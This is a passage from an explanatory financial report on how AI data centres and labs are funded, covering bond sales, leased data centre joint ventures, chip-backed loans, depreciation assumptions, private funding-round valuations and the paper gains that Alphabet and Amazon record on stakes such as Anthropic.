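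Prepayments are real cash on which Oracle pays no interest, but it must deliver the computing later without being paid again. The customer also has to find the money up front. If the customer is a lab that has just raised money from investors, those investors have in effect paid for Oracle's data centre.

### Bonds

The five companies sold $228.8bn of bonds between January and 8 October 2026, having sold no more than $50bn in any year from 2018 to 2024. These figures come from the Chinese brokerage Tianfeng Securities, as summarised in 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026). *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) gives a total of about $194bn, but it covers only the period to early August and leaves out Microsoft. If bond sales continued at the pace Tianfeng reports, the year's total would be about $297bn, close to the Bank of England's estimate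 of just over $305bn.

Bond sales of $300bn would equal almost two-fifths of the companies' capital expenditure, even though cash from operations covers most or all of that spending. Bond sales can be this large because the companies also borrow to replace bonds that fall due, buy stakes in labs, pay dividends and prepare for the following year's construction.

The gap could widen in 2027, when analysts expect spending on technology infrastructure to reach $1.2 trillion, according to Gerut. If the five companies' operating cash flow is $800bn this year, the most that Van Nieuwerburgh's projection seems to allow, and all of it grows as fast as Amazon's did, it would reach about $1.03 trillion. That would leave roughly $170bn for lenders and shareholders to supply, before any dividends. Apollo points out in *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* that the case for lending to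 these companies assumes that their operating cash flow will rise from $600bn to $2 trillion. Apollo, an investment firm that makes loans itself, has reason to care whether that assumption holds.

The bond investor PIMCO expects the companies to cut or delay some of their planned spending, as permit restrictions and rising costs slow construction, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). That would help lenders in the short run by spreading the borrowing over more years, but rent from the delayed data centres would also start later.

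Many other companies are also borrowing for AI. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of $599bn for all AI-related debt issued this year and reports a separate Federal Reserve measure of more than $680bn. Even the larger figure leaves out some debt that borrowers place privately with a few investors.

### Data centres that someone else owns

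A cloud company can lease a data centre instead of buying it. A separate company, set up for that one project, borrows to construct the building, owns it, and repays the lenders from the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2bn, of which $2.2bn is for the building, $0.4bn for power equipment, and $5.6bn for chips and other computing equipment. The building and power equipment last for decades, so they suit investors that want steady long-term income, such as insurers and pension funds.

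The best-known example is Hyperion, Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta announced the arrangement in October 2025, and it works like this:

1. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to own the campus. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%.
2. Meta put in the land and the construction it had already started. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7bn of cash, and Meta received a one-off payment of about $3bn.
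3. The two sides agreed to pay their shares of a total cost of about $27bn, which covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not the chips.
4. The Blue Owl side raised most of its money by selling about $27bn of bonds that mature in 2049. PIMCO bought about $18bn of them.
5. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus once it is complete. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can choose to extend it.
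6. Meta also guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the joint venture some of the difference, up to a cap.

The sums closely match Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates. Meta planned a campus of about two gigawatts, ten times the size of the one in the example above, so the building and power equipment should cost about $26bn. On the same basis, the chips would cost another $56bn. Meta has to fund those separately, so the joint venture pays for roughly a third of the project.

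If Meta had built the campus alone, the whole $27bn would have counted as its capital expenditure and any loan as its debt. The joint venture keeps most of the cost out of both figures. If construction spending runs evenly over four years, the outside owners are paying about $1.4bn a quarter. Had Meta paid that itself, its free cash flow would have been around minus $3.5bn instead of minus $2.1bn. Meta pays later through rent, which reduces its operating cash flow.

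Under American accounting rules, a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when it starts, and the amount depends on how long the tenant is reasonably certain to stay. If the rent were $2.5bn a year (an invented figure), a four-year lease would add less than $10bn to Meta's reported obligations, although the bonds that depend on the rent total $27bn.

Whether this is really Meta's debt is disputed. The guarantee suggests that it is, because Meta would bear much of the loss if it left and nobody else wanted the campus. But lenders seem to treat such debt as somewhat different from the tenant's own. On 10 November 2026, PIMCO's figures showed that bonds backed by data centres leased to the large cloud companies yielded about 1.46 percentage points more than the tenants' own bonds. Lenders would not demand so much extra if they thought the two equally safe.

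A premium of 1.46 points on $27bn is nearly $400m a year, which the tenant ultimately pays through its rent. In return, the tenant gets lower reported debt and the option to leave. The premium was close to 1.8 points in late September and fell as construction delays reduced the supply of new bonds, so part of it came from oversupply rather than risk. PIMCO, a large holder of the bonds, expects the premium to fall further and would profit if it did.

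Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such structures move risk around without removing it. A cloud company's reported debt can stay low while the project company that owns its data centre borrows heavily. Repaying that debt takes decades and depends on a few tenants and on unpredictable demand for AI. The lenders then include investors who would not knowingly have bet on AI. The BIS expects the role of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market, to grow rapidly.

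Nobody has a full count of these obligations. Alphabet's latest quarterly report lists $130.5bn of data centre and energy leases that have not started, and $98.5bn of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). S&P Global Ratings publicly tracks 32 rated North American data centre deals with $105.3bn of debt (EconoTimes, *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance*, 2026). About 58% of that debt is project finance, in which lenders rely on one project's income, as at Hyperion. Another 26% is asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by income from assets such as leases.

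Mark Habib, who oversees digital infrastructure at S&P, warned in October that the largest cloud companies may carry more AI-related debt than public information shows (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026). The Bank of England puts their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including ordinary debt and off-balance-sheet commitments. This is the most they could owe, not a forecast of losses, since much of it is payment for things they will use.

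### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave, the specialist cloud company, doesn't have an advertising or retail business to pay for its equipment. It borrowed $2.3bn against chips in 2023 and arranged about $7.6bn more in 2024. These loans follow a similar pattern. A customer signs a contract to rent computing for several years. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips and the contract, and the subsidiary draws on the loan as the chips arrive. The customer's payments cover running costs, interest and principal, and CoreWeave keeps the rest. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips.

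Suppose such a company buys $100m of chips with $80m of borrowed money and $20m of its own. The customer pays enough to leave $30m a year after running costs, for four years. Repaying the loan in four equal annual payments at 9% interest costs $24.7m a year, so the company keeps $5.3m a year, or about $21m in total. That only just recovers its own $20m, so nearly all of its profit depends on what the chips can earn from year five onwards, when the loan has been repaid but the original customer may have left.

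Lenders face most of their risk earlier. If the customer stops paying after two years, the lenders are still owed about $43m. They lose money unless they can sell the chips for at least 43% of the original price or find another customer quickly. The customer's ability to pay therefore matters at least as much as the value of the chips. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus, and few companies are as creditworthy as Microsoft.

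Loan terms have become much easier. CoreWeave's 2023 loan carried an interest rate almost ten percentage points above the benchmark, while the rate on its $2.6bn loan in July 2025 was four points above it. Lenders may have become more confident because the earlier loans performed well. But the 2025 loan paid for equipment to serve OpenAI, which was a weaker source of repayment than Microsoft because it was losing money and relied on investors.

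### How long a chip lasts

A company chooses how many years of use to assume for its chips, and this choice can turn a loss into a profit without changing its cash flow. Tarn, the invented company from the start, made its $10m profit by assuming that its $100m of computers would last five years. The table shows the results of assuming three or six years instead, if the computers actually last six years and Tarn earns the same $30m a year before depreciation.

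| $m | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash brought in | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| Profit, assuming three years | −3.3 | 30 | 80 |
| Profit, assuming six years | 13.3 | 13.3 | 80 |

The assumed lifespan moves profit between years but doesn't change the total. Tax doesn't alter this in the United States, because tax law sets its own depreciation schedule. If Tarn assumed six years but the computers become useless after three, it still has $50m of their cost on its books and must count that as an expense immediately. Its total loss is $10m, the same as under the three-year assumption, but shareholders learn about it at the end instead of gradually.

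The assumed life of servers makes a material difference to profits at the large companies. Alphabet, which has assumed six years since 2023, spent $159.8bn on property and equipment in the twelve months to September. If two-thirds of that went on computing equipment, the usual share for an AI campus, yearly depreciation on it would be about $18bn over six years and about $36bn over three. The $18bn difference, from one year's purchases alone, is around 11% of Alphabet's current yearly operating profit. Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4bn, less than a sixth of that quarter's capital expenditure, so it will rise substantially under either assumption. Microsoft's profits are also becoming more sensitive to the assumed life, since about 75% of its capital expenditure now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, compared with 50% a year earlier.

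The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that chips last only two or three years and that the large companies would understate their depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases better chips roughly every year, and newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a company short of power may replace chips that still work. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen them last that long, and that chips from 2020 were still heavily used. Both had a financial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells the chips and Burry was betting that its shares would fall.

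The companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the speed of progress in AI. In the same month Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

Rental prices are better evidence than either side's arguments, and so far they support longer useful lives for chips. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts in September 2026 that the company had renewed the contract or found a new customer for every chip whose contract expired that quarter, at prices 20% above the original contract, 龙 reports. Most of those chips were at least four years old, an age at which they should have been nearly worthless under Burry's assumption.

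But Oracle was renting them out during a severe shortage, the same one that led Anthropic to pay a premium for short-term computing. Old chips are worth most when customers can't get new ones, and the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end the shortage. Chips that were four years old in 2026 also came from before the boom, when companies bought far fewer. The larger batches from 2025 and 2026 will reach that age around 2030, possibly all at once and with plenty of newer chips to compete against.

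The accounting argument doesn't affect free cash flow, which counts the full price of a chip when the company pays for it. But free cash flow doesn't show how long chips last. If they wear out or become obsolete in three years, the companies will have to replace them twice as often as the six-year assumption implies, and today's capital expenditure will have been closer to a running cost.

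## How a private funding round sets a company's valuation

Some of the money that the labs spend on computing comes from selling shares to investors. Until Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both sold shares privately, to investors they had chosen, in deals called funding rounds. Each round brings in cash and gives the company a new valuation, even if the investors buy less than 1% of the company.

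### How a round works

1. The company's managers and existing investors negotiate with one or more large new investors, known as leads. They agree what the company is worth before the new money arrives, its *pre-money valuation*, and what rights the new shares will carry.
2. They divide the pre-money valuation by the number of existing shares to get a price per share. The count normally includes shares that staff could buy with stock options, and even options that the company has set aside but not yet granted.
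3. The company creates a new class of shares and amends its charter, the legal document that lists the rights of each class.
4. Other investors join at the same price. They send their money, sometimes on several dates known as closes, and receive new shares.
5. The price per share times the number of shares, old and new, gives the *post-money valuation*.

Investors wired OpenAI $11bn on 6 November 2026 in the first close of a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That valuation excludes the new money, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Adding the $11bn gives a post-money valuation of about $1.261 trillion, so the new investors own 11 ÷ 1,261, or 0.87%, of the company. Nobody bought or sold the other 99% in the round. In March, OpenAI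 raised $122bn at a post-money valuation of $852bn, so investors in that round bought a 14% stake.

The two valuations imply that the price of an OpenAI share rose by about 47% between March and November, if the number of shares stayed the same. On paper, the existing shares gained almost $400bn, about 36 times the cash that arrived in November.

OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September, then lowered it in October after some investors objected. At $1.4 trillion, $11bn would have bought 0.78% of the company instead of 0.87%. The cut gave the new investors an extra stake worth about $1.2bn and lowered the headline valuation by $150bn.

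Even at the lower price, OpenAI has struggled to fill the round. It first wanted $30bn, then cut its target to as much as $20bn, and by 1 December it had given investors more time to commit, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Investors had reason to hesitate, as OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5bn in the third quarter. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company also told them in September that its annualised revenue was $50bn, nearly $20bn less than the figure it gave a month earlier.

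None of this reluctance affects the $1.25 trillion valuation. On a stock exchange, shareholders who think a price is too high can sell, and other doubters can bet against the shares. In a private round, doubters simply don't invest, so the price reflects only the investors who accepted it. Existing shareholders have an extra reason to accept the price, because most of them value their old shares at the newest price. Shares in a private company are hard to resell, though, so a careful buyer should ask for a discount.

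### Why new shares can be worth more than old ones

The post-money valuation treats every share as if it were worth as much as the newest one. But most private investors buy *preferred shares*, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. If someone buys the company, the most common right lets these investors either take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything, or convert their shares into ordinary ones and take their percentage of the price.

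Tarn, the invented company, raised $60m by selling 6 million ordinary shares at $10 and had 54 million shares already. Suppose its investors had insisted on preferred shares. Suppose too that a buyer will take over Tarn next year and that two outcomes are equally likely: the buyer pays $900m or pays only $30m. (We ignore interest and any debt.)

| | Buyer pays $900m | Buyer pays $30m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
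| 6 million new shares, $m | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Value of one new share | $15 | $5 | $10 |
| 54 million old shares, $m | 810 | 0 | 405 |
| Value of one old share | $15 | $0 | $7.50 |
| Whole company, $m | 900 | 30 | 465 |

Suppose investors pay $60m for 6 million new preferred shares in a company called Tarn, at $10 each, giving them a tenth of its 60 million shares. If Tarn is sold, they can either get their $60m back before other shareholders are paid or convert to common shares and take a tenth of the price. Suppose also that Tarn is equally likely to sell for $900m or $30m. At $900m the new investors convert and receive $90m, and at $30m they take all of it. Their shares are therefore worth $10 each on average, which is what they paid, while the older common shares are worth only $7.50 each. Tarn as a whole is worth $465m, but its headline valuation is $600m, because that figure prices all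 60 million shares at $10. The headline is 29% too high even though nobody was too optimistic about the company.

Stronger rights widen the gap. Some investors are entitled to twice their money back, or to be paid before earlier preferred investors as well as ordinary shareholders. Others negotiate protection for a stock market listing, when preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and lose their right to a refund. These investors may ask for a veto over listings at a low price, or for an IPO ratchet, which requires the company to give them extra shares if it lists below an agreed price.

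In October 2014 the payments company Square sold shares to investors at $15.46 each, which implied a valuation of $6bn. The deal included a ratchet, a term that entitled those investors to $18.56 worth of ordinary shares for each share they held when Square listed. Square listed thirteen months later at $9 a share, 42% below the price they had paid, and had to issue them about $93m of extra shares. The investors made a 20% gain, while an employee's ordinary share was worth $9.

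### How far headlines overstate value

The Square example comes from *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017), the main attempt to measure the problem. The paper covers 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1bn. Lawyers and law students read the companies' charters and recorded the rights of each class of shares. The average company had eight classes.

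Their method runs the Tarn calculation backwards, with thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. Suppose investors put in an amount I at a post-money valuation P, and a buyer later pays X for the company. If they are the only preferred investors, a standard preferred stake pays out:

**the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and the smaller of I and X**

For Tarn's investors, I is $60m and P is $600m, which gives the $90m and $30m in the table. Gornall and Strebulaev then assume that a company's value moves at random, with a volatility of 90% a year, until the company is sold, lists or fails, which takes four years on average. The more valuable the company is by then, the more likely it is to list. For each outcome, they work out what every class of shares would receive. In a sale, holders convert only if that pays them more. In a listing, they usually have to convert even if they receive less, unless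 their class has a veto. Their estimate of the company's fair value is the starting value at which the newest shares, on average and after discounting for time, are worth what investors paid for them.

The table shows their results for an imaginary company with a headline valuation of $1bn. The company has just raised $100m in every row except the last two.

| Rights of the newest shares | Fair value, $m | Headline is too high by |
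|---|---|---|
| Money back in a sale | 771 | 30% |
| Money back in a sale, ahead of all earlier investors | 736 | 36% |
| Twice the money back in a sale | 514 | 94% |
| Money back in a sale or a listing | 639 | 56% |
| Money back in a sale, 25% gain in a listing | 572 | 75% |
| Money back in a sale, only $10m raised | 695 | 44% |
| Money back in a sale, $400m raised | 874 | 14% |

A small round therefore overstates value more than a large one with the same rights. If investors put in $400m instead of $10m, shares worth the new price make up more of the company. OpenAI's November round was tiny relative to its valuation, like the $10m case. But OpenAI had raised far more from earlier investors than the imaginary company had, and large earlier rounds reduce the overstatement if those investors have similar rights. Press reports on the November round give the share price but not the rights attached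 to the shares, so outsiders cannot tell how far $1.25 trillion is from a fair value.

In the final 2019 version of their study, Gornall and Strebulaev found that headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and that 14 of the 135 companies were valued at more than twice fair value. The share price in the latest round overstated the value of ordinary shares, which most employees hold, by 56%. Almost half of the companies would not have been unicorns at fair value.

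In the 2017 version of Gornall and Strebulaev's paper, the most overvalued company was the jewellery business Kendra Scott, whose $1bn valuation was 267% above its estimated fair value. Special rights for new investors can also hide a fall in a company's value. In August 2008, after three failed rocket launches, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, but it had to promise the new investors twice their money back if the company was sold. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had dropped by 67%.

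The largest companies had smaller gaps. Uber's $68bn valuation was 12% too high and Airbnb's $30bn was 15% too high. The average gap for the ten most valuable private companies in the sample was 23%, which is probably a better guide to an AI lab than the 48%. But Uber's gap would have been 52% if its newest investors had been able to veto a listing at a low price.

These figures depend on assumptions, including a volatility of 90%, which is high for a big company. Nasdaq companies worth more than $1bn had a volatility of only 32% between 2011 and 2016. Cutting the assumed volatility to 50% lowers the median overstatement only from 37% to 34%. The median is more sensitive to assumptions about how companies exit. It falls to 23% if they always choose between a sale and a listing in the way that suits ordinary shareholders, and rises to 48% if every company worth more than $1bn lists.

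The method also assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares. If they overpaid, its estimate of fair value will be too high as well. It can show that a headline valuation misinterprets the price investors paid, but not that the price itself was too high.

### How mutual funds value the same company

Mutual funds, which pool the savings of ordinary investors, have to publish a value for each private share they own, so researchers can compare how different funds value the same share. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) compares these values for 334 share classes in 199 companies, held by 43 fund managers between 2010 and 2018.

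Different managers' prices for the same share class on the same date varied by 9.6% on average, about the difference between $19 and $22. In one case in ten, the variation was above 24.8%. Funds run by the same manager almost always used the same price, probably because a single committee sets prices for all of them. Managers left their prices unchanged in 46% of quarters, and large increases tended to come when the company raised more money. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, the price rose by an average of 47% from one round to the next and fell in only 6 of 96 rounds. OpenAI's increase from March to November is almost exactly that average.

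After a new round, fund managers raised about 60% of their older shares to the new price, although the older shares usually had weaker rights. A second study, *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023), uses a model much like Gornall and Strebulaev's to estimate that the newest shares were worth 48% more than the older ones that funds held. The funds valued the older shares at 43% above the model's estimate, so they had almost ignored the difference. Managers with more experience with private companies made smaller errors.

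A company that has not yet listed can have several prices at once, even in one investor's books. Amazon holds all of Anthropic's convertible notes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Amazon valued the notes at $146.2bn, or $79.44 for each Anthropic share they could become, while Anthropic valued them in its own accounts at $130.5bn, or $70.91 a share. On the same date Amazon valued its preferred shares in Anthropic at $56.40 each.

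### What happens when private companies list

Listing a company's shares tests the private price with a much larger group of buyers. Anthropic sold shares at $589.01 each in its last private round, in May and June 2026, which is equivalent to $58.90 after its ten-for-one split in September.

| Anthropic share price | $ | Change from last private round |
|---|---|---|
| Last private round, May–June 2026 | 58.90 | – |
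| Price in the public offering, 18 November | 83.00 | +41% |
| First trade on the Nasdaq, 19 November | 111.50 | +89% |
| Close on 19 November | 97.17 | +65% |

Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share was above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors, Katz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. The shares then closed 17% higher on a day when the Nasdaq index fell by 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). American share indexes were at seven-month lows, Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, so a general rise in the market cannot explain the gain. Faisal reports that some insiders had hoped for more than the $1.5 trillion valuation, after early expectations of around $2 trillion.

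Share prices are a safer basis for this comparison than total valuations, which depend on which shares are counted. The $1.5 trillion reported at the $83 offer price implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports $1.3 trillion at the $97.17 closing price, which implies about 13.4 billion. The smaller count presumably leaves out staff options and the shares Amazon's notes could convert into. At the closing price, the larger count would give about $1.75 trillion.

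The offering price of $83 is better evidence of Anthropic's value than the closing price of $97.17. Buyers in the offering paid $81.3bn, more than seven times what OpenAI raised in November, after reading a prospectus with audited accounts. But they bought only about 5% of the company. The closing price came from people trading some of those shares, and a modest change in demand can move the price a lot when so few shares are for sale. The price fell from $111.50 to about $97 in the first half hour. The next morning it was down another 6% or so before the market opened, according to The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO*.

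Public investors paid far more than $58.90 on the first day in November, which is strong evidence that the private round had not inflated Anthropic's price. The first day could not show what the price will be once existing holders are free to sell and many more shares can reach the market. It also can't settle whether $58.90 was right in May, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the start of the year and the third quarter, and the public therefore bought a much bigger business than the private investors had. Both prices are too high if both groups are too hopeful about future revenue.

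Other companies have done much worse. WeWork, which rents out office space, reached a private valuation of $47bn in January 2019 in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. It filed to go public that August, but once public investors saw its losses, they would pay only a fraction of that price. WeWork withdrew the offering within weeks, and SoftBank rescued it in October at a valuation of about $8bn. It went public in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

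Preferred rights explain very little of that collapse. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that WeWork's $18bn valuation in March 2017 was only 18% too high, well below the average overvaluation they found. The main mistake was the price itself, which a single enthusiastic investor, SoftBank, could keep raising because it provided most of the money in the later rounds. Preferred rights did explain most of the fall in Square's valuation between its 2014 round and its listing a year later. The fair value calculated from the 2014 round was $2.2bn, close to the $2.66bn at which Square listed, excluding the money raised in the listing.

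Gornall and Strebulaev looked at the 44 companies in their sample that had listed, been acquired or failed by August 2017. On average, this happened 18 months after the last private round. The table sorts the companies into five groups by how well they did.

| Group | Final value as a share of last private valuation | Average overstatement in the last private round |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | 1% | 79% |
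| Next fifth | 56% | 62% |
| Middle fifth | 97% | 52% |
| Next fifth | 119% | 50% |
| Best fifth | 213% | 43% |

The five groups average 97%, so the headline valuations were about right overall, but a third of the companies ended at least 41% below their last private valuation. Companies whose newest investors had demanded the strongest protection tended to do worst, which suggests that those investors had recognized the risks. With only 44 companies, that link is suggestive at best.

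The 97% figure is also hard to reconcile with the study's own estimates. If headlines overstated these companies by more than 50% on average, their fair value was about two-thirds of the headline and would have had to rise by about half in 18 months to reach 97%. The gap may arise partly because stronger companies list sooner. Another 91 companies in the sample were still private, and the weaker ones had good reason to put off a listing that would reveal a lower price. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern among companies backed by mutual funds, of which about 45% had listed after five years and about 40% were still private. The study's fair values may also have been too low.

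OpenAI will face the same test if it lists in the first half of 2027, as it now plans. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless investors become keener on AI. If it lists a fifth below November's price, the investors who wired $11bn will have lost about $2.2bn on paper. If their shares carry a guarantee like Square's, OpenAI will have to give them extra shares to make up the difference, which shifts the loss to its other owners, including staff.

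## How a rise in one company's valuation becomes another company's profit

When OpenAI or Anthropic sells shares at a higher price, its existing investors, some of them listed companies that publish quarterly accounts, have to decide what their own shares are now worth. A *mark* is the value at which an investor records a holding, and a *paper gain* is a rise in the mark of something the investor has not sold. Alphabet's paper gains were about $99bn between April and June 2026, more than twice what it made from running its business.

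### How companies revalue a stake

Shares in a private company have no daily price, so under American accounting rules an investor can keep them on its books at what it paid. When the private company sells the same or a similar kind of share to someone else, the investor adjusts the recorded value to the new price, allowing for any difference in rights. It must also write the shares down if they have lost value. Both kinds of change go into the investor's net income.

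The investor values listed shares at the market price on the last day of the quarter, and the change since the previous quarter also goes into net income.

Investors usually account for a convertible note as debt. They estimate its value every quarter, even if no one has traded it, and record the change in *other comprehensive income*, not net income. The gain reaches net income only when the investor sells the note or converts it into shares.

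Investors with significant influence over a company's decisions use a different method. Microsoft, which owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, records its share of OpenAI's losses and does not mark its stake up to the price of each new funding round.

Suppose an investor pays $10m for 1 million private shares in Tarn, the invented company, and lends it another $10m through a note that converts into 1 million shares. Tarn does well in the first quarter, and both sides estimate that the note is worth $15m. In the second quarter Tarn sells new shares at $20. In the third it goes public, the note converts, and the shares end the quarter at $25. They fall to $18 in the fourth. The table ignores interest and tax.

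| Quarter | Investor's net income, $m | Investor's gains outside net income, $m | Tarn's charge on its own note, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: business grows | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| 2: new round at $20 | +10 | +5 | −5 |
| 3: listing, price $25 | +20 | −10 | −5 |
| 4: price falls to $18 | −14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +16 | 0 | −15 |

In the first quarter the investor's private shares stay at $10 each because nobody has bought one, while its own estimate of the note's value implies $15 a share. In the third quarter the shares add $5m to its profit and the note adds $15m, of which $10m had built up outside net income. By the end of the year the investor has received no cash from Tarn, but it holds shares that cost $20m and are worth $36m, a gain that matches the $16m total.

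The accounting method for private shares mostly produces gains, because companies rarely sell shares below their last price. Alphabet recorded $114.2bn of gains and $0.6bn of losses on its private holdings in the first half of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

### Alphabet's gain and loss

Alphabet's operating income grew by 30% from a year earlier in both the second and third quarters of 2026, but its net income nearly quadrupled in one of those quarters and fell by 25% in the other.

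| $bn | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 40.8 | 40.6 |
| Gain or loss on shares it owns | +99.0 | −8.7 |
| Pre-tax profit | 138.8 | 32.4 |
| Gain or loss as a share of pre-tax profit | 71% | 27% |
| Net income | 112.2 | 26.5 |
| Net income a year earlier | 28.2 | 35.0 |

The second-quarter gain came mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX, but Fortune (2026) found it unclear how much each contributed. Private shares accounted for $77.4bn of the gain and listed and other shares for $21.4bn. This split doesn't show each company's contribution, because SpaceX was private until it listed on 12 June. At the end of June, after SpaceX had left the private group, Alphabet held $124.3bn of private shares under this method, $87.9bn of which it had revalued during the quarter. Alphabet describes the group as primarily one private company, which it does not name. That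 company is probably Anthropic, since it raised $65bn from investors that quarter.

SpaceX caused most of the third-quarter loss. *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell from $170.86 at the end of June to $150.86 at the end of September, almost exactly their opening price on the day they listed. At the end of June, Alphabet had $94.1bn of SpaceX shares that it could not yet sell, and a fall of that size would have cut their value by about $11bn. Gains elsewhere presumably offset part of that. The overall loss reduced Alphabet's tax charge by $1.9bn, so it took $6.7bn off net income.

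The comparison with 2025 exaggerates the decline, because Alphabet's profit in the same quarter that year included a $10.7bn paper gain on shares it held (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

Alphabet has turned very little of its reported gains into cash. The shares it sold in the first half of 2026 brought in $992m more than it originally paid for them, or 0.7% of the $135.9bn of gains it reported for the period. It cannot sell $14.1bn of its SpaceX shares until the third quarter of 2027.

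### Amazon's two prices for Anthropic

Amazon names Anthropic in its accounts, so its gains are easier to follow.

| Quarter | Amazon's operating income, $bn | Pre-tax gain on Anthropic in net income, $bn | Net income, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 21.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 30.3 |
| July–September 2026 | 28.1 | 0.04 | 20.7 |

The first-quarter 2026 figures come from Amazon (2026). In the second quarter, Amazon had $53.4bn of other income, mainly because Anthropic sold shares at a much higher price in its funding rounds. Anthropic held no round in the third quarter, so the gain almost disappeared and Amazon's net income fell slightly, although its operating income was 61% higher than a year earlier.

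Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon valued its whole Anthropic holding at $238.7bn on 30 September 2026, with $146.2bn for the notes and $92.5bn for the preferred shares. Amazon valued the notes at $79.44 per share, 41% more than the $56.40 per share it used for the preferred shares.

Much of that gap comes from the accounting method. Amazon had to estimate the notes' value on the day, and it took into account Anthropic's "anticipated securities offerings". It could not do the same for the preferred shares, because their valuation had to be based on completed share sales, not expected ones. They were still valued using the private round in May and June, at about 4% below its price of $58.90 a share, presumably because Amazon's shares have weaker rights than the newest ones. If Amazon had valued the preferred shares at $79.44 as well, its holding would have been worth $38bn more.

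Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5bn, $15.7bn less than Amazon did. Nobody had traded the notes, so both companies had to estimate their value, which depended mainly on what Anthropic's shares would fetch in a public offering. The notes convert into about 1.84 billion shares, so a difference of $8.53 a share explains the entire gap. When a company values its own debt, the value also reflects its own credit. Cape Fear Advisors consider some gap normal but find no explanation for one this large. Each estimate happened to suit the company that made it, since a higher value gave Amazon more assets and a lower one gave Anthropic a smaller loss. Per share, both estimates were below the $83 at which Anthropic sold shares to the public seven weeks later.

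Amazon stated in its 2024 annual report that it records gains on its Anthropic notes in other comprehensive income. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic's charge on the notes was about $21.9bn that quarter. If Amazon had included a gain of that size in its net income, the total would have been nearly $40bn instead of $20.7bn.

The listing replaces estimates with a market price. This table shows what Amazon's holding would be worth if the notes and preferred shares convert into the number of ordinary shares that Amazon's own valuations imply.

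| Holding | Amazon's mark, 30 September, $bn | At the offer price of $83, $bn | At the first day's close of $97.17, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 146.2 | 153 | 179 |
| Preferred shares | 92.5 | 136 | 159 |
| Total | 238.7 | 289 | 338 |

Convertible notes usually turn into shares when the borrower goes public. If Amazon's notes converted in November, the gains that had built up outside its net income move into net income, as they did for Tarn's investor in the third quarter of the example. Those gains are probably close to $100bn, judging by Anthropic's charges on the same notes. The preferred shares would add another $67bn if Anthropic's price ends the year at $97.17. Amazon could therefore report a fourth-quarter profit several times its previous record without any increase in sales.

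Amazon's profits would then depend much more on Anthropic's share price. A 10% fall from $97.17 would cut its pre-tax profit by about $34bn, more than its operating income in any of the three quarters above. Until the listing, Amazon could report a steady value for its preferred shares in Anthropic between funding rounds, even if investors were losing confidence.

### Why Anthropic lost money by becoming more valuable

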